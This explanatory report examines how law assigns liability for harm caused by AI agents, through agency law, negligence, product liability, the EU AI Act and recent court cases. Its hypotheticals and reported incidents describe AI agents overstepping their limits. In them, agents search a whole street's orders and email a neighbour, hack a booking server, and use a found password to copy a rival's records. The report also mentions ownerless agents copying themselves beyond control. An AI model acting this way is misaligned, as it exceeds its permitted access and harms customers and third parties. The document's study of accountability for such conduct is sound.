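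Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the retailer may not learn of such a risk. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, or may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also arise only when the parts are combined, so that each company's choice was reasonable on its own terms and none is fully to blame. Regulation that puts the whole burden on the retailer then makes it liable for risks it can't understand or control.

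This is a better objection than the claim that learning machines are unpredictable in principle, because it would remain true even if the agent behaved consistently. It also suggests a remedy, since companies can share information. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators could issue guidance on what firms should ask their suppliers. Such guidance would make it harder for a supplier to refuse to answer, but it would not force one to answer or help with risks that nobody has noticed.

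### How agency law attributes an agent's acts

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. The law often separates them, and can hold a company liable for an act without finding anyone there to blame. Agency law, which governs what happens when one party acts on another's behalf, has long done this with human agents. American lawyers often rely on a summary of this law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. A commentary on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, applies three of the *Restatement*'s doctrines to AI agents.

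- Actual authority is permission that the company gave the agent. The retailer gave it expressly when it set the agent to pay refunds of up to $500. It may also have given authority by implication, for example if staff watched the agent hand out goodwill vouchers for months and never objected.
- Apparent authority depends on what the company led outsiders to believe. If the agent promises a customer $900 despite its $500 limit, she may reasonably rely on the promise, because the retailer presented the agent as its support desk and never told her of the limit.
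- Ratification happens afterwards. If the agent orders 200 replacement lamps without authority, and the retailer learns of this but keeps the lamps and sells them, a court may treat the order as authorised.

The fit isn't perfect, because the *Restatement* requires an agent to consent to its role, and it's doubtful that software can. Two American statutes on electronic transactions partly avoid this problem. Gervais and Nay explain that these statutes recognise contracts that "electronic agents" form without human review. The company supplies the necessary intent when it deploys the software.

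A company doesn't reduce its responsibility by giving an AI agent more autonomy. A company that gives a human agent a broad task bears the risk of how the agent carries it out, and Gervais and Nay think the same should apply to software. On their view, a retailer that tells its AI agent to "do whatever keeps customers happy" takes on more risk than one that lists the permitted remedies.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has drafted a rule for software in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template that binds nobody until a country adopts it. According to Reed and colleagues, the rule makes the user of an automated system responsible for the resulting transactions, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. The retailer would probably have to honour a mistaken $90 refund on an $80 lamp, but it could refuse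 a refund of $80,000 because any customer would know it was a mistake.

A test based on what the programmer intended would be harder to apply to an agent. The Business Times describes a Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, in which a faulty trading system made cryptocurrency deals at 250 times the market rate. The court considered what the programmer had intended, which made sense because the software always followed its instructions. Nobody programmed the refund agent's choice of words, so a court would learn little from a programmer's intentions. The UNCITRAL rule avoids this problem by also considering what the customer should have realised.

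These contract rules protect people who deal with the agent. The customer whose neighbour learned about her pregnancy tests had not relied on any promise, so she would need a different claim, such as one for negligence or breach of data protection law.

### Status, attribution and governance

Gervais and Nay offer a more general approach to such cases by separating three questions. Status concerns whether something is a legal person with rights and duties. Attribution concerns whom the law treats as having done an act, and with what intent. Governance concerns how to manage risk and pay for harm, such as through regulation and insurance. A court can attribute the refund agent's email to the retailer even though the agent has no legal status.

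Gervais and Nay argue that a court can find that software acted intentionally without effectively making it a person. They give three reasons. First, the finding applies only to the legal question at hand, so software whose conduct counts as intentional in a civil claim doesn't automatically have a guilty mind in criminal law. Second, a human or a company still bears the responsibility. Third, the software gains no rights, such as a right to own property or to sue.

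They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. In the neighbour's case, the factors don't all support the same conclusion.

| Factor | What a court would examine | The email to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The distance between what people directed and what the system did | Large: nobody suggested asking a neighbour |
| Goal persistence | Whether the system adapted to obstacles and carried on | Present: it couldn't confirm the delivery, so it tried another way |
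| Inducement of reliance | Whether its design led people to trust it | Weak: the customer was harmed without relying on it |
| Opacity | Whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did | Mixed: the logs show the steps but not why it chose them |
| Deployment context | Whether the setting was high-risk or the users vulnerable | Mostly ordinary, although the information was sensitive |

If a court treated the email as intentional, the retailer could not dismiss it as a random malfunction. Gervais and Nay think this would stop each company in the chain from using the system's autonomy as an excuse. But they do not say how to weigh the factors, so two judges could reach opposite results on the same facts. The law firm Jones Walker praises the framework but notes that the factors are not yet a recognised legal test.

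In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed several claims to continue in a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot. The claims rested on allegations about the chatbot's design and the foreseeable harm, so the court did not need to decide whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person. It also did not decide whether the company was at fault or adopt a general rule about artificial intent.

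### "The machine did it" as a defence

Air Canada used the most direct form of this defence when it blamed its chatbot for wrong advice on bereavement fares. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, which shows how weak the argument sounds to someone who has to decide a real claim. The decision carries limited weight elsewhere because it came from a small claims tribunal and doesn't bind American courts. It also concerned wrong information given to a consumer, not an agent that moved money or changed records.

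The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, argued more subtly in its defence that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood model. Reed and colleagues describe how its automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority then recovered debts from them in ways that caused serious, lasting damage. Its defence is close to Matthias's reasoning, but here the organisation that used the system relied on that reasoning to avoid responsibility.

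According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch data protection authority rejected the defence because an organisation that deploys a decision-making system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it. A parliamentary report of December 2020, *Unprecedented Injustice*, confirmed this approach. Reed and colleagues take the regulator's position from its advice on a bill, which carries less legal weight than a court ruling. But the case answers the worry about gaps in one important respect, because the tax authority chose the system and acted on its scores, even if no official intended to discriminate.

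Reed and colleagues report that the French, British, Italian and Greek regulators took the same view of Clearview AI, which collected more than three billion facial images from the internet. The regulators held the company responsible for the automatic collection and refused to attribute it to the algorithm. None of these three cases involved a modern agent choosing its own steps, so they don't settle how a court would treat the midnight booking. But they suggest that an organisation will struggle to escape responsibility by arguing that software performed the act.

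### What California's AB 316 removes

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants in civil lawsuits who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The rule covers the AI laboratory, the software company and the retailer, but each can still blame the others.

As Jones Walker explains, the law leaves other defences in place and does not create strict liability, which would make a defendant pay regardless of fault. If the customer sued the retailer in California over the email, it could still present evidence on:

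- Causation: her family already knew, so the email made no difference.
- Foreseeability: no reasonable company would have expected the agent to contact a neighbour.
- Comparative fault: she had told the agent to "ask anyone on the street", so she bears part of the blame.

The foreseeability defence may partly allow the forbidden argument that the agent acted on its own. If the retailer shows that the agent never contacted a third party in 50,000 test cases, that is legitimate evidence of what the retailer could have expected, but it also amounts to saying that the agent did something surprising on its own. Courts will have to distinguish the two arguments.

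The law still changes what the retailer has to prove. The retailer has to show that its own conduct was reasonable, and showing that the agent chose the act is not enough. Jones Walker suggests that records of limits, tests, approval steps and the settings in use at the time would help. A company without such records may find the remaining defences hard to use.

### Making the agent a legal person

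A legislature could instead make the agent itself answerable. Companies have no minds, but the law already treats them as persons that can own property, make contracts and pay damages. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that what an AI system truly is doesn't matter for this purpose. It treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that lawmakers can adjust to solve a given problem. For example, an agent could have a duty to compensate people but have no right to vote.

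The case for giving AI agents legal personhood is strongest when an agent has no owner. A court can attribute the refund agent's acts to the retailer that deployed it. But if a system runs on rented servers, earns its own money and has copied itself many times since its anonymous creator lost control of it, the court has no principal to whom it can attribute the harm. Personhood would at least give victims something to sue.

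Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law, sorting them by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. A Pomeranian is a low-risk system with a clear owner, such as New York City's business chatbot, which wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips. A pit bull is a dangerous system with an owner, a fox is a harmless system without one, and a wolf is a dangerous system without one. Weinstock suggests corporate-style liability for agents that nobody can trace to a person, which would include wolves.

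An obvious objection to making an agent a legal person is that it has no assets and nobody can sanction it. Gervais and Nay argue that personhood would make an AI system responsible even where no court could meaningfully fine it or obtain compensation from it. Punishing one copy of an agent may also achieve nothing, because the agent can continue in another copy. Lawmakers could require each AI person to hold money, but whoever provided it might use the arrangement to limit their own losses. Suppose the retailer moved its refund agent into a separate AI company with $10,000 in the bank. If the agent caused $200,000 of harm, the victims would receive five cents for each dollar they lost, unless the law kept the retailer liable as well.

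*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new legal entity called an "A-corp" to help identify which AI acted, answers part of this objection. It accepts that AI systems may feel neither fear nor pain, but says that agents pursue goals and act in complex ways that tend to achieve them. A penalty could therefore work by making those goals harder to reach, without causing fear or pain. For example, a fine might change the behaviour of an agent that needed money to carry out its plans.

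That could deter some future agents, but only those with a lasting goal and assets that matter to them. The refund agent has neither, because it starts each claim afresh and any fine would come out of the retailer's account. Even if an agent did respond to fines, fining it would not satisfy a customer who wanted to know why the retailer had let it search her neighbours' orders.

For agents that have an owner, then, personhood mainly gives the owner a way to avoid responsibility. For agents without one, it may be better than nothing, but a victim would be compensated only if the agent held money that a court could seize. Weinstock also proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions, and he and his colleagues want regulation to keep dangerous, ownerless agents away from anything they could damage. A bank could refuse transactions from untagged agents without knowing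 who had created them or whether they were legal persons.

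## How law divides liability between developers, deployers and users

Even when the law attributes the refund agent's act to the retailer, the AI laboratory, the software company and the team leader may also be liable. The victim chooses the legal basis for the claim, such as negligence, product liability or a statute, and each has its own test. Most of these tests depend on what a party knew and what it could have prevented.

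### What each party knows and can prevent

No one in the chain has complete information, and each party can prevent different failures. The laboratory can retrain the model or warn the companies that use it. The software company, which chose the agent's tools and default permissions, can build in checks. The retailer can narrow the permissions or switch the agent off. The team leader can do little beyond wording requests to the agent carefully.

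Reed and colleagues use "deployers" to mean the firms between the laboratory and the business user, which differs from the EU AI Act's definition. They point out that these firms are often smaller and less technically capable than the laboratory, yet adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs.

Suppose the retailer sells digital photo frames and lets the agent remotely erase frames that customers have returned. After an update, a flaw in the model makes it confuse long serial numbers. The agent erases a frame that is still on a customer's shelf, along with the only copies of her family photos.

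Excessive permissions led to the email about the pregnancy tests. The agent needed to read one order but could search every order on the street.

A reckless instruction can do as much damage. Suppose the team leader suspects some customers of returning goods they bought from a rival shop. She tells the agent to get proof and says she doesn't care how. The agent finds the rival's password in an old email, logs in and copies its sales records.

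| Failure | Who could most easily have prevented it | Likely main defendant | Who else may be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flaw | The laboratory, by testing the update, or the software company, by checking the serial number against the return | The software company, which made the agent | The laboratory, and the retailer if it ignored a warning |
| Excessive permissions | The retailer | The retailer | The software company, if its default settings were too broad |
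| Reckless instruction | The team leader | The retailer, as her employer | The team leader herself |

The victims will probably name the retailer in all three lawsuits, since it may be the only company they have heard of. An employer is usually liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, so the rival can sue the retailer over the team leader's instruction. When a private person's own assistant misbehaves, there is no employer to sue.

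### Negligence

To win in negligence, the owner of the photo frame must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that this kind of loss was foreseeable.

The retailer clearly owes its customers a duty of care, but duties between strangers are harder to establish. Singapore's discussion paper of May 2026 illustrates this problem with the case of the agent that hacked a server to book a midnight class. The Business Times explains that a duty normally requires two parties to be close enough for one to have the other in mind, and the company that built the model had never heard of the cloud provider whose server the agent attacked. Courts have found duties between distant parties, but finding one when an agent crosses five companies' systems would extend those rulings considerably.

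A similar event may already have happened in Australia. An agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get its user into a sold-out fitness class and removed someone else from it, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. The person removed had no dealings with the user or the developer.

A breach is easy to show when a precaution was cheap and obvious. Limiting the agent to the order in question would have cost the retailer almost nothing and prevented the agent from accessing the neighbour's street. A breach by the laboratory is harder to show. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, expects claimants to have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the norms for reasonable AI safety practice are still forming.

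Causation may be the hardest step to prove. In the class-booking case, the cause could be the user's request, a gap in the deploying company's safety rules or something the model learned in training. The Business Times notes that identifying which one was responsible would require training data, system logs and proprietary code that an ordinary consumer will never have access to.

Even with good records, the owner of the photo frame may be unable to prove that the update caused her loss. Suppose the old model erased the wrong frame twice in every 10,000 resets and the new one does so three times. If the update added errors without preventing any old ones, it caused one in three of the new model's wrong erasures. A civil court normally requires proof that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the loss, so a claim based on the update alone would fail. If the new model instead erased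 the wrong frame five times in 10,000 resets, the update would have caused three in five of those errors, and she could win.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that this difficulty isn't new. In medical malpractice cases, nobody may know whether proper treatment would have saved the patient, and courts have found ways to deal with that. Some American states, for example, let a patient claim for a lost chance of recovery. By analogy, the owner of the frame in the first example might recover a third of her loss.

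Courts can also infer fault from the event itself. Anat Lior, another law professor quoted by Axios, says a court may not need the underlying data if a self-driving car runs a red light. Erasing a frame that nobody has returned looks similar, because a basic check should prevent it.

What each defendant could foresee may differ. If the laboratory saw its model confuse serial numbers in testing, it could foresee the loss before the retailer could. Once the laboratory passes on a clear warning, the retailer can foresee the loss too, and will look careless if it keeps running the agent unchanged. A warning can therefore move much of the liability from the laboratory to the retailer, provided it is specific enough to act on. The retailer learns little from a general statement that the model may make mistakes.

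In January 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that issues statements on how private law applies to new technology, published a consultation draft on liability for AI harms in England and Wales. The draft starts from the position that an AI system has no legal personality. Even a final statement would not bind a court, although judges may find it persuasive. Reed and colleagues cite the draft when they consider whether using an AI system is more like appointing a human agent or using a machine. They add that neither comparison makes the user's liability absolute, because liability depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the user took.

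Negligence is less useful when a loss is purely financial, because common-law courts are reluctant to compensate such losses between strangers. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused would do better to sue the retailer for breach of contract.

### Product liability

Product liability lets a victim sue the maker of a defective product. Under strict product liability, the victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused a loss, but not that the maker was careless.

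American law usually separates manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect means the item departs from its intended design, and it generally does not matter how careful the maker was. For design and warnings, courts usually consider whether a safer design or a better warning was reasonable, a test close to negligence. Herbosch argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. If they did, the owner of the photo frame could recover without proving that anyone had been careless with the data, though she would still have to show that the data was inadequate.

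American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes them as moving toward treating it as one, and cites the Florida case over a Character.AI chatbot, in which product liability claims went forward. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. That classification alone wouldn't make liability strict, because one ground for liability in the bill is a developer's "failure to exercise reasonable care", as quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill.

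The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules.

December 9 is also the deadline for member states to pass laws carrying out the directive. A claimant has to sue under her country's version, so she should check whether it is in force and what it says. If her country misses the deadline, she can't rely on the directive itself against a company, because a directive binds only states. National laws may also differ on whether a maker can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

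The directive would help the owner of the photo frame because it covers the destruction of personal data. She could sue the software company as the maker of the agent and the laboratory as the maker of a defective component, and each could be liable for the full loss. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect, a causal link or both once she shows that they are likely, and the company then has to rebut the presumption. The company can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if an update under its control caused the defect.

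A maker who offers free and open-source software outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds an open model into a commercial agent is responsible for the resulting product. This partly answers a question Axios raises about agents built on open models.

The directive covers neither of the other two failures. A privacy violation doesn't trigger liability under it on its own, so the customer whose neighbour learned about her pregnancy tests would claim under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for distress as well as financial loss caused by a breach. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the rival shop, which is a company, would have to sue in negligence or under a computer misuse statute.

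### Strict liability or fault

The Business Times argues that strict liability creates a moral hazard because a company that pays the same whether or not it tested its agent loses its incentive to test. The payment for a single accident is the same either way, but the company pays less in total if testing prevents accidents.

Suppose the refund agent leaks 30 addresses a month, each leak causes $100 of harm, and testing that costs $1,000 a month would prevent 20 of the leaks. Under strict liability, the retailer pays $3,000 a month if it doesn't test. If it does, it pays $2,000, half for the tests and half for the remaining 10 leaks. Testing therefore saves it $1,000 a month, even though having tested is no defense when a leak occurs.

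Under a negligence rule, the retailer should also test, because it then pays only for the tests. The customers bear the $1,000 of harm from the remaining ten leaks. In this example, both rules lead to the same precautions but differ on who pays for the remaining harm. The moral hazard objection is stronger when a company can't reduce its accidents much, or when it has too little money to pay for them.

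Strict liability puts the remaining cost on the company that profits from the agent, and the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness inside a system she can't inspect. It also gives the retailer a reason to consider how much work the agent should do. A court in a negligence case would probably examine how well the retailer tested its emails, but not whether it needed to send 20,000 of them.

One argument for fault-based liability is that strict liability might discourage useful products. Herbosch worries about systems that mostly benefit people other than the company providing them. A company that had to pay for every harm but could charge for only some of the benefit might offer too little of the service. Calo tells Axios that, under current law, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. He also thinks negligence law can still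 push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

Strict liability can also fall on the wrong company. If the retailer has to pay for every flaw in the model and can't recover the money from the laboratory, the laboratory has less reason to fix those flaws. Lior thinks frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies should share it if their hosting or deployment decisions contributed to the harm. That would work in the case of the photo frame but not the neighbour's email, because the laboratory couldn't have known that the retailer had given the agent access to a whole street's orders.

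### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Regulators enforce them with fines, and the Act gives victims no general right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs such claims. A breach of the Act could still help a victim claim compensation, because the Product Liability Directive presumes a defect if a product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.

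The duties on high-risk systems depend on a company's role. The Digital Omnibus postponed their start from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, though many guides still give the original date.

- Under Article 16, the developer must make sure that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, records, human oversight and security. It must run a quality management system, have the system assessed before putting it on the market, and correct or withdraw it if it falls short.
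- Under Article 26, besides assigning people to oversee the system, the deployer must follow the developer's instructions and monitor how the system works. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the developer and the authorities.
- An employee who uses the system at work has no separate duties under these articles, because her employer is the deployer. Someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes isn't a deployer either.

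A deployer can legally become a developer without writing any code. Article 25 makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the retailer used its refund agent, which is probably not high-risk, to rank job applicants, the retailer would take on all the provider duties in Article 16.

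The software company would then no longer count as the provider of that system. It would still have to cooperate with the retailer and supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system. A single sentence in the company's terms could therefore leave the retailer with a provider's duties but little of what the company knows about the agent.

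The Act partly addresses that gap through duties on model suppliers. Since August 2025, laboratories that supply general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on them documentation about the models' capabilities and limits. This would help the software company with the serial-number flaw only if the laboratory had looked for the flaw and found it.

### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are considering how far developers of hiring software are liable under older discrimination laws. In 2023, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday rather than the employers that used its recruiting platform. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that those employers had rejected him for more than 100 jobs.

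In 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. She let the rest of the case continue on the theory that a supplier can be liable as the employer's "agent". The word is used here in its older legal sense and refers to Workday, to which employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring, not to an AI agent.

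On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed most of an amended complaint to proceed. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law shouldn't cover applicants and jobs in other states. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, she accepted for now the applicants' allegation that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software disadvantages disabled people by using stand-ins for disability, such as employment gaps, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

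More than 15,000 people have joined a collective age discrimination claim that Judge Lin provisionally certified in May 2025. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse a separate request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which cites the two court filings, reports that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two firms built the three disputed features and that each customer turns them on and configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group.

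No court has found that the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did. Its argument about configuration is serious, because a feature that one employer uses to reject people might be switched off at another. But if every applicant had to sue separately, a pattern across hundreds of employers would be very hard to prove. Each employer sees only its own applicants, so Workday may be the only party that could detect and correct such a pattern.

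The theory could extend to other AI agents. If the refund agent refused claims more often when customers wrote in a second language, those customers might try to sue the software company as well as the retailer. They would need a discrimination law that covers sales to consumers and applies to companies acting as a seller's agents.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Mobley's case could extend liability back to a developer. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, an appeals court instead treated an agent's act as the user's. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and in November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute.

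The result depended on how the Assistant works. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon argued that these instructions made the Assistant's acts Perplexity's own. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a customer's address, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*.

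A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit overturned it on August 4. The judges held that "access" means entering a computer system and that, on the evidence before them, the user had done so with Perplexity's help. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also applied the rule that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, partly because Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary users to criminal charges.

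The Ninth Circuit's ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as saying it did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including for torts such as negligence. National Law Review suggests that the outcome could differ if the developer's own servers contacted the website, if the developer controlled the passwords, or if the agent acted without a specific instruction.

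The decision protects Perplexity but may expose its users to legal risk. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Customers are unlikely to read a shop's terms before asking an agent to buy something. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman warns that people could face significant legal risk if they have to check whether every website permits their agent.

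On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's further attempt to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint and now alleges that Perplexity made a statement to the appeals court that data from its own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on December 1 that the district judge had narrowed the amended claims but let those about iPhones and iPads proceed. The August ruling depended heavily on technical details, so the outcome could differ for phones if the technical arrangement there is different.

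### Intent under the CFAA

The Ninth Circuit decided who had entered Amazon's computers, so it didn't have to decide whether an AI agent's conduct can be intentional. According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker had raised the issue during argument, asking, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

The question matters because of what a claimant must prove in a case like Amazon's. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and thereby obtained information. The loss must come to at least $5,000 within a year.

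Suppose the rival shop brings such a claim over its sales records. The access was clearly unauthorised, and the rival can prove its loss if it spent $8,000 investigating the intrusion. Intent is harder to establish. The team leader wanted proof and said she didn't care how the agent got it, but she never told it to log in to the rival's system and may not have known that the password existed.

If the agent is only her tool, as the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests, the court has to look for intent in her or the retailer. The rival could argue that she deliberately avoided knowing what the agent would do by saying she didn't care how. That argument would be much weaker if she had only asked the agent to "check for suspicious returns". A court could instead treat the agent's own goal-directed conduct as intentional and attribute it to the retailer, as Gervais and Nay propose, but no established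 rule under the CFAA requires this. Dickinson Wright notes that computer crime laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill now before Congress, is meant to fill this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on October 1, 2026. It has separate tests for developers and for operators, the companies or people who run an agent.

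An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop hacking offences by operators or developers.

The developer test does not depend on intent. A laboratory that measures its models' hacking skills before release could hardly deny knowing about them, and one that avoided measuring them might still have had "reason to know". The dispute would then be over whether its safeguards were reasonable, as in negligence. Prison is a severe penalty for what may amount to carelessness, although Murphy presents the threat of prison as the way to make executives develop AI responsibly.

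The operator test is less clear, because MeriTalk's wording applies recklessness to the agent, and software probably cannot consciously disregard a risk. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* also quotes Hawley, who applies recklessness to people and would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, the team leader's instruction is a clear case of recklessness. The retailer's liability would be less certain if it had trained her well and forbidden such requests.

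Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley has argued for holding AI developers to the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers. Yet both tests in his new bill depend on some form of fault. The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright reviewed it on November 9. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a separate proposal with a similar name, dates from July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

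### Chains of agents from several firms

Suppose the refund agent asks a courier company's agent for help with a missing parcel. The courier's agent asks another firm's address-checking agent, which posts the customer's new address in a directory that anyone can search. The customer had moved to escape a violent former partner, who finds and injures her. Nobody at the retailer or the software company had chosen or heard of the address-checking firm.

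Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that most legal rules assume a single agent whose developer the court can identify. In product liability, the maker of a sound component can often avoid liability, leaving it with the company that assembled the product. Here the refund agent assembled the parts halfway through a task, and its developer never specified them. An employer's liability for its staff depends on authority, and nobody authorised this combination. A court could treat the firms as joint wrongdoers, but it would need to know what their agents exchanged in order to divide the loss, and most systems don't record that.

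Srinivasan also argues that California's AB 316, which bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously, doesn't specify which of several companies loses that defence. This seems overstated, because the statute covers any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI, but she is right that it doesn't tell a court how to divide the damages. Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply its tools and components, which is impossible if the agent finds a supplier during a task.

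Srinivasan proposes three remedies, one of which is compulsory logging at each handoff. The log would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. No law yet requires companies to keep such records, but part of the technology exists. The OpenTelemetry project has published standard ways to trace an agent's actions and tool calls, and protocols from Anthropic and Google define how agents communicate across companies.

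She also wants each agent to have a verifiable identity that links it to its developer, because a log is of little use if nobody can tell who built the agents named in it. NIST made agent identity a priority of an initiative it announced in February 2026. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a House bill that would give NIST a year to write identity standards. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. A verifiable identity would show the customer which developer to sue over the address-checking agent, but it wouldn't prove that the developer was at fault.

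Finally, she suggests three possible rules for dividing the loss. Suppose damages for the customer's injuries come to $90,000, and a court assigns 50 percent of the fault to the software company behind the refund agent, 30 percent to the courier and 20 percent to the address-checking firm, which has gone bankrupt.

| Rule | What the customer receives | Who bears the bankrupt firm's share |
|---|---|---|
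| Joint and several liability: she can claim the whole sum from any of them | $90,000 | The software company and the courier |
| Proportional fault: each pays only its own share | $72,000 | The customer |
| Presumption against the company whose agent coordinated the work | $90,000, unless that company shows that others were mainly responsible | The software company at first |

Proportional fault depends most on good logs, because without them the court has no sound basis for assigning each party a percentage of the fault. Joint and several liability protects the customer better, but the courier might have to pay $90,000 for a mistake that was mostly someone else's and then try to recover the amount beyond its own share.

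The presumption helps by giving the software company a reason to log every handoff, since it needs those records to shift the blame. The company also controls which outside agents its own agent may call. It might respond by allowing only a few large partners, which would be safer but would shut out smaller firms. If the software company is itself small, the customer may win $90,000 in court from a company that can pay only $20,000.

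## Who bears the loss under contracts and insurance

If a court orders the retailer to compensate a customer, the retailer may not bear the whole loss. It may recover some of the money from the software company under their contract, or from an insurer.

### Four contract terms

Four kinds of term do most of this work.

- A warranty is a promise that something is true or will remain true, for example that the software company tests every update. If the company breaks the promise, the retailer can claim the resulting loss.
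- An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone for a specified loss, often including the cost of defending a lawsuit. It can apply even if the party paying did nothing wrong.
- A liability cap limits the total that one party can owe the other.
- An exclusion removes a type of loss altogether, most often lost profits.

### A $1 million claim

In the retailer's hypothetical contract, the software company warrants that it tests every update. It indemnifies the retailer only against claims that the agent's output infringes someone's copyright. Neither party owes the other for lost profits, and the contract caps the software company's total liability at $100,000, about what the retailer pays it in a year.

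One Friday, the software company installs an update without testing it. Over the weekend, the agent emails 4,000 customers' addresses and order details to the wrong people. Those customers sue the retailer together, and it settles for $1 million, or $250 each. The retailer also loses $200,000 in profit as shoppers go elsewhere.

The indemnity doesn't apply, because this isn't a copyright claim. The retailer can claim under the warranty, since the logs show that the errors began with the untested update. But the cap limits that claim to $100,000, and the exclusion rules out the lost profit. Although the software company made the mistake, the retailer bears $900,000 of the settlement and $1.1 million in all.

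Small changes to the contract or the evidence would divide the $1 million settlement very differently.

| Situation | Software company bears | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer proves the breach and there is no cap | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The retailer proves the breach and the cap is $100,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 |
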